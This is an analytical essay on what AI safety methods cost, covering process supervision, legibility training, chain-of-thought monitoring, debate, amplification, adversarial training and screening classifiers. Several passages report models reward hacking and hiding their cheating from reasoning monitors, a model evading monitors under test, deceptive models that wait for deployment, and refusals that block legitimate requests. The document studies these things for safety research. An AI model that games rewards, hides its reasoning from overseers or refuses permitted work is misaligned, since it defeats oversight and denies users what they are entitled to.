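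Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a harder set of problems, where it significantly outperformed outcome supervision. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. They collected 800,000 step labels from people, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues, and found that choosing carefully which solutions to label made the labels more useful.

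In both studies, process supervision performed at least about as well as outcome supervision, so its disadvantage was almost entirely in training. If each label took 20 seconds, even 800,000 labels would take about 4,400 hours, which needn't be a serious burden for a large company. But a step in a research-level proof might take a specialist an afternoon to check, while almost any adult can check a step of grade-school arithmetic.

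### Why outcome rewards took over

Despite these results, DeepSeek relied on outcome rewards rather than process supervision for R1-Zero. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that his company has tried to keep to a rule of scaling up optimisation on the outcomes of reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself.

One reason is that a process-supervised reward model makes mistakes. Choosing the best of 96 answers exploits those mistakes only a little, but a long run of reinforcement learning gives the model being trained many chances to find them. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that step scores help a model learn which parts of its reasoning deserve credit, but that models trained directly on the scores can exploit their systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that a learned step grader brings back the opportunity for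 gaming that automatic checks of the final answer had removed.

These graders also tend to work only on the kind of problem they have seen. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models usually fail on mathematics harder than GsM8K and MATH, and do worse than an ordinary language model prompted to criticise each step. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on these graders is still concentrated in formal subjects, where logic settles whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* extends the method to answering questions from retrieved documents, where the grader also has to check that the documents support each step. *BioPRM* (2026) extends it to laboratory protocols in biology, which required a new collection of labelled examples.

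Instead of paying people to label steps, developers can generate the labels automatically. The model finishes the problem several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. This replaces human labour with compute, and a ten-step solution could need up to 80 extra attempts. It also changes what the label measures, because a step now scores well if it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not anyone can follow it. The developer keeps a useful training signal but loses much of the human understanding that made process supervision attractive for safety. MONA has the same problem when its approval scores depend on observed results.

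The cost of having people grade each step therefore rises with the difficulty of the problem. If no available person can judge a step, more labels won't help, and the system has much the same performance ceiling as one that depends on an overseer's foresight.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Rewarding a model only for right answers may produce reasoning that people find hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correctness. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

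The researchers then tried to preserve legibility, meaning how easily someone can check the reasoning. They set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover to play two roles. The helpful role rewarded the prover most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role rewarded it most for incorrect solutions that did. The next verifier trained partly on these solutions, which made it harder to fool.

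The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for the contractors to judge over the rounds. By the end, they were as legible as the original model's and substantially more accurate. But OpenAI put the gain in accuracy at half that of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

The game also takes more compute to train. Each round starts again from the original models, so a developer who ran five rounds of equal length would need about five runs of reinforcement learning where an unsafe rival would need one. The verifier adds little to this, since in the main experiments it had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable. One as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate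 the mistakes of a model like itself.

It isn't clear how much of the legibility tax is permanent. Accuracy improved in later rounds, so more training might close part of the gap. The researchers also point out that the tax would have looked smaller if they had stopped the unconstrained training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more readable. But grade-school mathematics is easy to explain, and the tax could be larger in subjects where good judgments are hard to put into words.

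Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the loss came from using the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate the two tasks. They first train a solver only for correctness, then train a "translator" model to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. The solver loses no accuracy, but the developer has to train a second model and generate a second text for each answer.

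A translated solution can show that an answer is correct without showing how the solver found it. For example, the solver might guess a theorem and the translator might then prove it. That is fine for someone who only needs the theorem, but much less useful for someone who wants to know why an agent proposed a plan, because the translation could leave out the agent's real reasons.

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward for R1 was a much milder requirement, based on the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that it slightly reduced performance, and accepted the loss because people found the result more readable. The gain in legibility was also small, since reasoning written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

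### Leaving the reasoning alone

A model's reasoning may reveal most about its intentions when nobody has trained that reasoning to look good. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) used one language model to monitor another for reward hacking in programming tasks. The monitor caught much more when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning alerted the monitor. The model completed more tasks honestly and cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

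OpenAI advised developers to avoid strong pressure of this kind, even though it had slightly improved performance. Giving up that improvement is one form of what OpenAI's researchers call a monitorability tax. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, also describes readable reasoning as a valuable opportunity for safety, but acknowledges that monitors will miss some misbehaviour.

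At first this requirement added very little to the cost of training, because it mostly means not rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself. Developers need no step labels or verifier, and a rival would probably choose to reward only outcomes anyway.

Unfiltered reasoning may be unfit to show to customers, which makes the product somewhat worse. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, partly so that nobody would later have to train that reasoning to be presentable. A developer can instead show users a summary written by another model, which takes extra compute. Hiding the original text also gives the developer a commercial advantage, because competitors can't train their own models on it. Pachocki says this was a secondary reason for OpenAI's decision.

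### A smaller model that thinks for longer

The other form of monitorability tax comes from the choice of model. A large network does more computation for each word it writes, so it can leave more of its reasoning unwritten, while a smaller network may need to write more of it down to solve the same problem.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured this with a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. The researchers trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. They then varied how long each model reasoned and compared the models' monitorability at equal capability on 13 evaluations.

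Suppose a developer plans to run a large model with little reasoning. A smaller model that reasons for longer could be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would take more compute per answer. If the developer instead used that extra compute to let the large model reason for longer, the large model would be slightly more capable than the smaller one but much harder to monitor. OpenAI describes choosing the smaller model as accepting "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability".

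Using a smaller network that writes more can take no extra compute, because the compute for each token is roughly proportional to the size of the network. A network a quarter as large can write four times as many tokens with the same compute. However, it has to write them one after another, so the customer may wait longer, and OpenAI didn't include waiting time in its comparison. It also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others, so exactly how much extra writing makes up for a smaller network is uncertain.

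The smaller model can replace the larger one only up to its own best performance. A customer who needs everything the larger model can do with long reasoning can't get it from the smaller one, however long they wait. For routine work, the tax is a modest inference cost or a small loss of capability, but at the frontier it could put a hard limit on performance.

There may be no general rate at which developers can trade capability for monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak relationship between the two, and it varies by model and type of task. In one small model, training on instruction-following made the reasoning highly monitorable but substantially reduced performance. In another, programming ability and monitorability tended to rise together. OpenAI found that monitorability improved early in its large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little,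 so ordinary training doesn't always make reasoning harder to read.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

The competitive disadvantage of requiring readable, checked reasoning could grow sharply if rival models stop using words for part of their reasoning. Inside a language model, information passes through a series of layers as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. An ordinary Transformer must turn the last layer's result into a token before that result can influence another full pass through the layers. The model therefore has to write something down to solve a problem that needs a long sequence of dependent steps.

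Latent reasoning removes this restriction by letting the model feed vectors back into itself. In Coconut, a method published by Meta researchers in 2024, the model's last hidden vector replaces a word as its next input. In tests with a small model, Coconut needed far fewer steps than written reasoning. It did better on logic puzzles that required searching through many possibilities, but worse on grade-school mathematics. A vector can carry more information than a word, and it doesn't commit the model to one line of thought. But reasoning in vectors has no supply of training examples comparable to the enormous amount of reasoning people have written.

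A looped Transformer, or recurrent-depth model, passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, reports that in some studies looped Transformers matched the performance of standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings held for commercial systems, a developer that refused to use loops would need 2 to 10 times as much compute as a rival that used them. Even twice the compute would be hard to afford for a company with many customers.

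The savings were reported in research studies, so they may not carry over to the largest models. The best sign that looping is commercially attractive is OpenAI's use of it in part of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. But Astra still writes out reasoning, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep that reasoning legible. Astra therefore suggests that a small amount of latent reasoning can be competitive at scale, but it provides little evidence about whether a system that reasons entirely in vectors could be.

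### The decline in Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day the release began, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes a stronger description from the model card, "a substantial decrease". OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. Astra was also better aligned than Sol overall in OpenAI's assessment, but OpenAI is less able to confirm good behaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

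Pachocki told critics that he expected monitoring to become harder even without the loops, for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. He gives three in *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they write out no reasoning.

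The first of these makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone. An agent that never learned to communicate well with people and tools would be a poor product, so a developer has to supervise its messages to them while trying to keep that training from affecting its private reasoning. The more the two blend together, the more useful training the developer would have to give up.

Better pretraining could be a larger problem, because a developer can't undo it without making the model less capable. If each generation does more of its thinking without writing it out, a developer who requires readable reasoning may have to use models further and further behind the frontier. The overhead would then grow with scale, making it a performance cost by the test of whether k stays constant. Two successive models from one company are weak evidence that this will happen. Pachocki thinks better training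 objectives, or monitors with access to the network's internal activity, could recover some of what developers are losing.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that could support such a standard. The measure estimates how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words, and companies could report it without publishing their full designs. If all the leading developers kept to a common limit, each would still pay more to run its models, but none would fall behind the others by keeping its models' reasoning readable.

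## Recursive, adversarial and multi-model training

Several alignment proposals use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, because readable reasoning doesn't help much if it is too long or difficult for anyone to check. In amplification and other recursive methods, copies of the model assist a human supervisor. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge. Both approaches could let people supervise work they couldn't judge alone, and so raise the limit that human judgment puts on imitation and myopic training. Adversarial training can also use a second model to look for the first one's failures. But the extra models and searches have to run during training, which takes compute and time.

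### Where the extra compute comes from

Suppose a safe developer trains on as many episodes as an unsafe rival, but also runs an oversight process on a share q of them. If one oversight call costs r times as much as an ordinary episode, the training overhead is

k = 1 + q·r

Amplification shows how large r can become. Suppose a person breaks each question into five smaller ones, down to four levels below the original question. The resulting tree contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 questions. If answering each one costs as much as an episode, and 2% of episodes get this treatment, k is about 16.6.

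Training in rounds avoids running the whole tree, because each oversight call needs only five answers from the previous round's model and one step to combine them. That reduces r to 6 and k to 1.12.

| Share of episodes with oversight (q) | k if each call runs the whole tree (r = 781) | k if each call consults a trained model (r = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.006 |
| 2% | 16.6 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 79 | 1.6 |
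| 100% | 782 | 7 |

In the comments under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, Christiano said his goal for amplification was an overhead of about 10%. He thought this could work if oversight was cheap compared with the rest of training. It could also work if only a minority of episodes needed oversight, perhaps because the model was mostly learning how to operate in its environment, as long as each call wasn't too expensive. He called it "a big open question" whether this was possible. By the formula, a 10% overhead covers oversight of one episode in 60 when r is 6, but only one in 7,810 when r is 781.

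The low k of 1.12 depends on the rounds sharing one training budget. A four-level tree takes four rounds, so if each round needed as many episodes as the rival's whole training run, k would be about 4.5.

### Amplification on toy problems

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) measured the overhead on five toy problems. In one, the model had to find the distance between two points in a 64-point network. In another, it had to find where an item would end up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. A hand-written program stood in for the human and broke each question into simpler ones. A second model learned to predict the program's decisions, so the researchers didn't have to consult the program every time. They compared this method with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers.

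Amplification solved the problems with modestly more training steps and about twice as much compute per question. The doubling fits the formula, since producing an answer by amplification took roughly as much compute as ten training steps (in effect, r was about 10) and the model trained on each answer about ten times (so q was about a tenth).

Amplification also needed far less outside information. The researchers consulted the hand-written program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. If a person spent a minute on each item, 24,000 would take 400 hours and 10 million would take more than 80 working years. A method can therefore have a compute overhead of 2 and still need much less human labour.

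These problems were easy to divide, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could divide real ones. The comparison is also unusual, because amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers. On those tasks, a rival would probably train on something easy to measure, such as user satisfaction. This could be much cheaper than either method in the experiment, but it might teach the model the wrong thing.

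### Summarising books

Recursive training has also helped with a task that is slow for people to supervise. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, judging them only against the text the model had received for each task.

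This saved labellers a lot of time. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a whole book and more than another hour to summarise it, which was over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. The researchers estimated that in the time needed for about 100,000 labels, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

Wu and colleagues also found that training on just the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and the summary that combined them, worked about as well as training on the full tree. This would keep the cost of oversight down. But it may be a bad sign for performance, since training on the upper levels should have helped. The last large model they trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

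The best 175-billion-parameter model earned 6 out of 7 for over 5% of its summaries, a score that human-written summaries also sometimes received. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Mistakes in lower-level summaries accumulated in the higher-level ones. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, but the model had only a short extract and mistook this for a marriage proposal. Detective novels present a similar problem, because an early detail may seem too minor to include until the ending explains it.

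More training might have reduced some of these errors, and the researchers admit they chose the order of training ad hoc. But part of the shortfall comes from the decomposition itself, because no amount of training would recover a clue that the lower-level summaries had left out. In 2021 a rival would also have had to divide the book, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A rival can now use a model that reads the whole novel at once, so decomposition has become a disadvantage.

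### What debate could achieve in theory

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and the copy that a person finds more convincing receives the reward. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, training should favour honest answers.

The judge doesn't need to understand the whole problem. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says a function gives the wrong result, and the author replies that it follows the documentation for a software library. The reviewer then says the company uses a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number.

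Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives an idea of how much debate could help a judge. A judge working alone might settle problems that take polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debate could let the same judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

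Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano later extended this to a larger class, NEXP, by adding cross-examination, in which one debater challenges a single step of the other's argument. NEXP includes problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to check. For a problem described in 100 bits, a proof could have about 10³⁰ steps. A person could never read such a proof but could, in principle, judge a debate about it.

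Debate's performance ceiling could therefore be far above that of direct human judgment. But both results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. If the honest debater needs 10³⁰ steps to defend the truth, no developer can afford to train a model that wins honestly.

### The work of the debaters and the judge

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that honest debaters with limited compute can win on a narrower set of problems. Suppose a computation takes T steps, uses S units of memory, and sometimes calls on human judgment. The honest debater then needs on the order of T·log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited compute. Checking the debate takes on the order of S·log T steps, and people make only a fixed number of judgments, however long the computation is. For a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest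 debater does roughly 20 times the work of solving the problem, ignoring constant factors.

The judge can ignore almost all of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate about the output of a logic circuit with s gates. One debater writes down the value at every gate, and the other points to a gate where the value is wrong. The judge reads the gate's index, its value and its two inputs, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits, and checks the value against the inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits but the first debater still has to write about a million values, so debate saves human time here by using more of the models' compute.

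Doubly-efficient debate has a similar drawback, because the debaters must write out an entire argument that people could check given enough time. In the programming example, the programmer would have to document how every piece of the code works. Recursive debate is meant to avoid this by splitting a claim into smaller ones and arguing about only one of them, but a dishonest debater can exploit this splitting with an obfuscated argument.

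Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. Both debaters know this is false, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. With very little work, the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, and that could take more computing than is feasible.

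*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. A person judges only the last claim. The estimator no longer has to find the false claim. If one of 100 claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true, and the prover won't be able to find a large mistake.

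An honest estimator can provably compete with the prover, on average, with a limited amount of work beyond the prover's. But if the prover makes m smaller claims at each stage, the proven bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of m·2³ᵐ, which is 128 for two claims and about 164,000 for five. The work actually needed could be much less than the bound, but the guarantee is only practical when each stage has very few claims.

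An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller questions and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small chances of error in the smaller claims can't add up to a large chance of error in the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and each of those studies has a 1% chance of being wrong. The majority verdict then has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But if an argument has 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

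If every efficient argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer. Rejecting a true answer is safer than accepting a false one, but it limits performance in a way that further training can't fix. The theory guarantees a saving over writing everything out only if the argument is very stable. The definition of stability has also been hard to get right. The July 2026 version of the main proof corrects an error in an earlier one.

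### Training models to debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested debate on questions about short stories. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

The researchers first trained the debaters to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, then trained them in two further rounds. Each round added 7,512 pairs of speeches from debates on 1,252 questions. To find out which speech in a pair was better, the researchers continued the debate from both. Each debate had two turns, so it branched into four complete versions, and the judge scored all of them. A round therefore required about 10,000 verdicts, as well as the opponent's speeches.

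Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points without using correct answers as a training signal. But training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not clearly improve accuracy.

But most of the benefit may come from showing the judge arguments for both answers, which doesn't require a debate. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single persuader, 75% with arguments for both answers written independently, and 77% with debates. Debates with one turn also worked as well as those with two. On this task, developers could probably save compute by leaving out the replies, though replies may matter more when the judge has to follow difficult reasoning.

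Later work focuses more on how debate changes the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a fixed, weaker model judges the debates while a stronger one trains. The paper also cites an earlier finding that debate improved reasoning no more than a majority vote among the same number of answers. A developer who only wants better answers might therefore gain nothing from the extra resources debate requires, but one who wants a reward that is harder to exploit could still benefit.

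### Adversarial training

The simplest form of adversarial training searches for small changes to an input that make the model fail. Each search step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so taking K search steps before each model update multiplies training compute by roughly K + 1. This is the same formula with q equal to 1 and r equal to K. Seven search steps multiply compute by about 8, or by about 1.7 if the developer attacks only a tenth of the examples.

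Some variants of adversarial training use less compute because they take only one search step, or use the same calculation to change both the input and the model. These can reduce the overhead to a factor of 2 or less, but the model may remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. Adversarial training can also reduce performance. For example, image classifiers trained this way often do worse on ordinary images.

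Searching for attacks is harder with language models than with image models because words, unlike pixel colours, can't be changed by tiny amounts. A thorough search may try thousands of prompts to find one that works. Another model can write the attacks instead. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) has one model play both attacker and defender. This took about 44–48% longer than training the defender against fixed attacks, mainly because it used 50% more training samples. When both methods included an extra stage of supervised fine-tuning, they took almost the same time, about three and a half hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training against fixed attacks is itself a safety measure, so these figures don't measure the overhead compared with a rival that uses neither method.

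Some dangerous inputs may be impossible to produce during training. For example, a deceptive model might wait for convincing evidence that it has been deployed. Latent adversarial training avoids this problem by changing the vectors inside the network instead of the input. Developers can adjust these vectors gradually, so they don't need to find words that would have the same effect.

Relaxed adversarial training, one of the methods in Hubinger's proposals, doesn't need a specific input that makes the model fail. An overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training reduces this estimate along with the usual loss. Hubinger also considers inspecting the model from time to time instead. Relaxed adversarial training probably needs more oversight in total than these inspections would. If every episode needed an overseer call with r equal to 6, k would be 7.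 But relaxed adversarial training also teaches the model to pass the inspection, so it could use fewer resources than repeatedly training models that fail.

The model may learn to look safe to the overseer without being safe, much as OpenAI's models learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning. Hubinger expects the two methods to produce about equally capable systems if they work, so he compares them on safety and training cost.

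### Paying for a second model

Training two models need not double the compute. If both start from the same pretrained network, the developer pretrains only once. If fine-tuning takes 10% of the rival's total compute, fine-tuning a second model similarly brings the total to only 1.1 times the rival's. Debaters that share parameters don't need a second fine-tuning run, but they still have to generate several speeches for each question.

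*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies these repeated turns as a major expense. According to the survey, developers mostly use self-play to generate training data for weaker models rather than as a continuing alignment method. Generating data is a one-time cost that they can spread over several models.

The opponent may sometimes be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful. They designed protocols in which a single model proves its answer to the judge. These work if the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it were wrong, because the judge can then check a sample of them. One protocol requires a number of human judgments proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction that could be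 wrong without changing the answer. If ε is 1%, the judge needs on the order of 100 judgments, whether the full task involves ten thousand or ten million. But no protocol of this kind can work for every task, since some answers depend on every judgment being right.

### Calendar time

Compute overhead doesn't reliably show how long a method takes. In the toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues, amplification used twice the compute per question but took no longer, because a second machine generated the answers while the first trained the model. The rounds also overlapped, because the model was learning from assistants that were still improving. Other methods have steps that must run one after another, so they can be slow even when their compute overhead is low, and more chips don't help much.

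Human labelling causes one kind of delay. Wu and colleagues trained on comparisons between outputs of their latest model, so people couldn't do all the labelling in advance. They also started with passages from the beginning of each book and moved to higher-level summaries only when the model summarised those passages well enough. A developer can shorten each round by hiring more labellers, but the next round still can't start until they finish.

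Safety checks also slow training. In one version of amplification that Hubinger describes, the overseer inspects the model each time the training target changes, to catch deception early. The rounds therefore have to run one after another. Six rounds, each with two weeks of training, one of labelling and one of inspection, would take 24 weeks, only 12 of them spent on training.

Failed inspections can add much more time. If each inspection has an 80% chance of passing and the developer repeats any round that fails, the expected time rises to 30 weeks. If the developer has to start again from the first round after each failure, perhaps because nobody can tell when the problem began, it rises to about 56 weeks. Hubinger also considers that the model might never pass, because ordinary training might not produce networks that anyone can understand well enough. The developer would then have no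 system to deploy, however much compute was available.

These estimates all assume the developer already knows how to carry out the method. Kokotajlo's original post rated amplification as decently date-competitive, but Christiano replied that this would depend on how quickly researchers worked out how to do it.

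## Costs paid every time the system is used

Amplification, debate and adversarial training use their extra compute before a system's release. Other safety measures, such as a second model that checks each answer, run whenever someone uses the system. These measures raise the inference cost, which is the compute used each time a trained system runs. Inference cost doesn't fit neatly under either training competitiveness or performance competitiveness, the two categories in Hubinger's 2020 distinction, because it isn't part of training and the answers may be just as good as an unsafe rival's.

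In 2020 this gap looked small because Kokotajlo expected running costs to matter much less than the cost of creating a system. A commenter on *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* was more worried, and thought developers could sustain a high cost of building a system more easily than a high cost of running it. The commenter's example was an approval-based system that might still need human feedback long after people began using it.

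Since then, language models have started using much more compute per task. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, and agents may take hundreds of steps. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of the increase. Models are completing larger tasks, and they may also be using more compute on tasks of the same size. Developers can spread the cost of training over every use, but they pay for inference each time.

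Some safeguards add proportionally less compute when outputs are longer. Suppose checking the final answer takes as much compute as writing 1,000 tokens. The check would multiply the compute needed for a 200-token reply by six, but add only 2% for an agent that writes 50,000 tokens. This doesn't apply to a monitor that reads everything the agent writes, because its compute use grows with the length of the output.

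### Adding up the costs over a system's lifetime

The total cost of a system over its lifetime is

T + U·c

where T is the training cost, U is the number of uses and c is the cost per use. A safeguard that raises the cost per use by a fraction h adds h·U·c, which is the same as a training overhead of h·U·c/T.

Suppose a developer spends 40 units on training a model and 60 on running it. A safeguard that makes inference 10% more expensive adds 6 units, as much as one that makes training 15% more expensive. If people use the model twice as much, running it costs 120 units and the same safeguard adds 12, equivalent to a 30% increase in the cost of training. The developer has to choose the safeguard before knowing how popular the model will be.

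The split of compute between training and use varies by company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic has shifted toward research instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Free users may have accounted for up to another 7% in 2026.

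If a company spends as much on inference as on research and training, a 10% inference overhead costs as much as a 10% increase in research and training. With Anthropic's 2026 figures, including free users, it costs about as much as a 5% increase. These comparisons use company budgets for a period rather than the lifetime costs of one model. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so an overhead on the final training run alone would add less to the budget than the same percentage increase across all research and training.

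Some of what companies count as research is also inference. Anthropic's figure includes its own use of Claude, and a safeguard that covered every use would have to run there too. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of growing inference compute depend on whether developers use it to serve customers or as part of training. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers during training, and a safeguard that also runs on those answers raises the cost of training as well as the cost of use.

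When chips are scarce, inference overhead can limit a developer's output as well as raise its expenses. Anthropic states in its filing that customer demand exceeds its available compute, and that short-term compute typically costs more per unit. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicted a shortage soon, especially for agents that work with long documents or histories. If a developer can't get more chips, a 25% overhead means answering 20% fewer requests or taking compute away from research, which could delay the next model.

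Leike warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers who connect their software to a model can easily switch to another, so if a developer passes the cost on, a small price difference could lose it many customers over time. The developer could instead absorb the cost. In the first half of 2025, serving customers took about 88 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue, so a 10% overhead would have taken almost 9 of the remaining 12 cents. A year later, serving costs had fallen to about 15 cents, and the same overhead would have taken 1.5 cents. Anthropic could absorb that more easily, though it warns that its margins may shrink again.

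An expensive safe system could also remain much cheaper than a human worker. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks long enough that the models succeed half the time. Tripling the inference cost would raise this to about 9%. An employer with no access to the unsafe rival would still save money by using the safe system instead of a person, but an employer who could choose either system would pay three times as much for the safe one.

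### Turning lost performance into extra compute

Leike's performance tax treats worse answers as an inference cost too, which is why he counts always taking the better of two answers as a 100% tax. His second example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, which he counts as a 40% tax. By the rule he applied to two answers, it should be 30%. One of the four is the answer the model would have written anyway, so only three are extra. In general, taking the best of n answers on a share q of tasks gives a tax of

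q·(n − 1)

The figure of 40% would be correct if the model wrote one answer, someone discarded it, and the model then wrote four new ones. Neither figure includes the compute used to choose among answers. If judging an answer takes a tenth as much compute as writing one, always choosing between two answers takes 120% extra compute instead of 100%.

The conversion works only when further attempts have a real chance of success. Suppose an aligned model solves each problem in a set half the time, while its rival solves each one 75% of the time. With two independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, the aligned model also reaches 75%. But if it always solves the same half of the problems and fails the rest, more attempts won't help. Its average score on a single attempt is 50% in both cases, so you can't tell from that score whether the tax is 100% or infinite.

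Refusals often impose a cost that spending more can't remove. A user whose harmless image request breaks a blanket rule can't get the image by paying for more attempts. Leike mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with safety restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Competing generators with fewer restrictions became more popular, though he cautions that they differed in other ways as well.

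### What some safeguards cost in practice

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two extra models that screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the main model's answer as it is generated. Together they increased inference compute by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

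Anthropic's successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens every exchange with a test of the main model's internal activity that takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Suppose the first test uses 0.5% as much compute as generating the answer, the second uses 25%, and the first sends on 2% of exchanges. The average overhead is then 0.5% + 2% × 25%, or 1%. Anthropic put the actual overhead at about 1%, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

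Most of the first system's overhead came from its design, and further research removed it. A developer who rejected classifiers in 2025 because of that overhead would have been judging an early version. However, the low figure depends on most traffic being harmless. In the same example, the second test alone would add 12.5% if half the exchanges looked suspicious.

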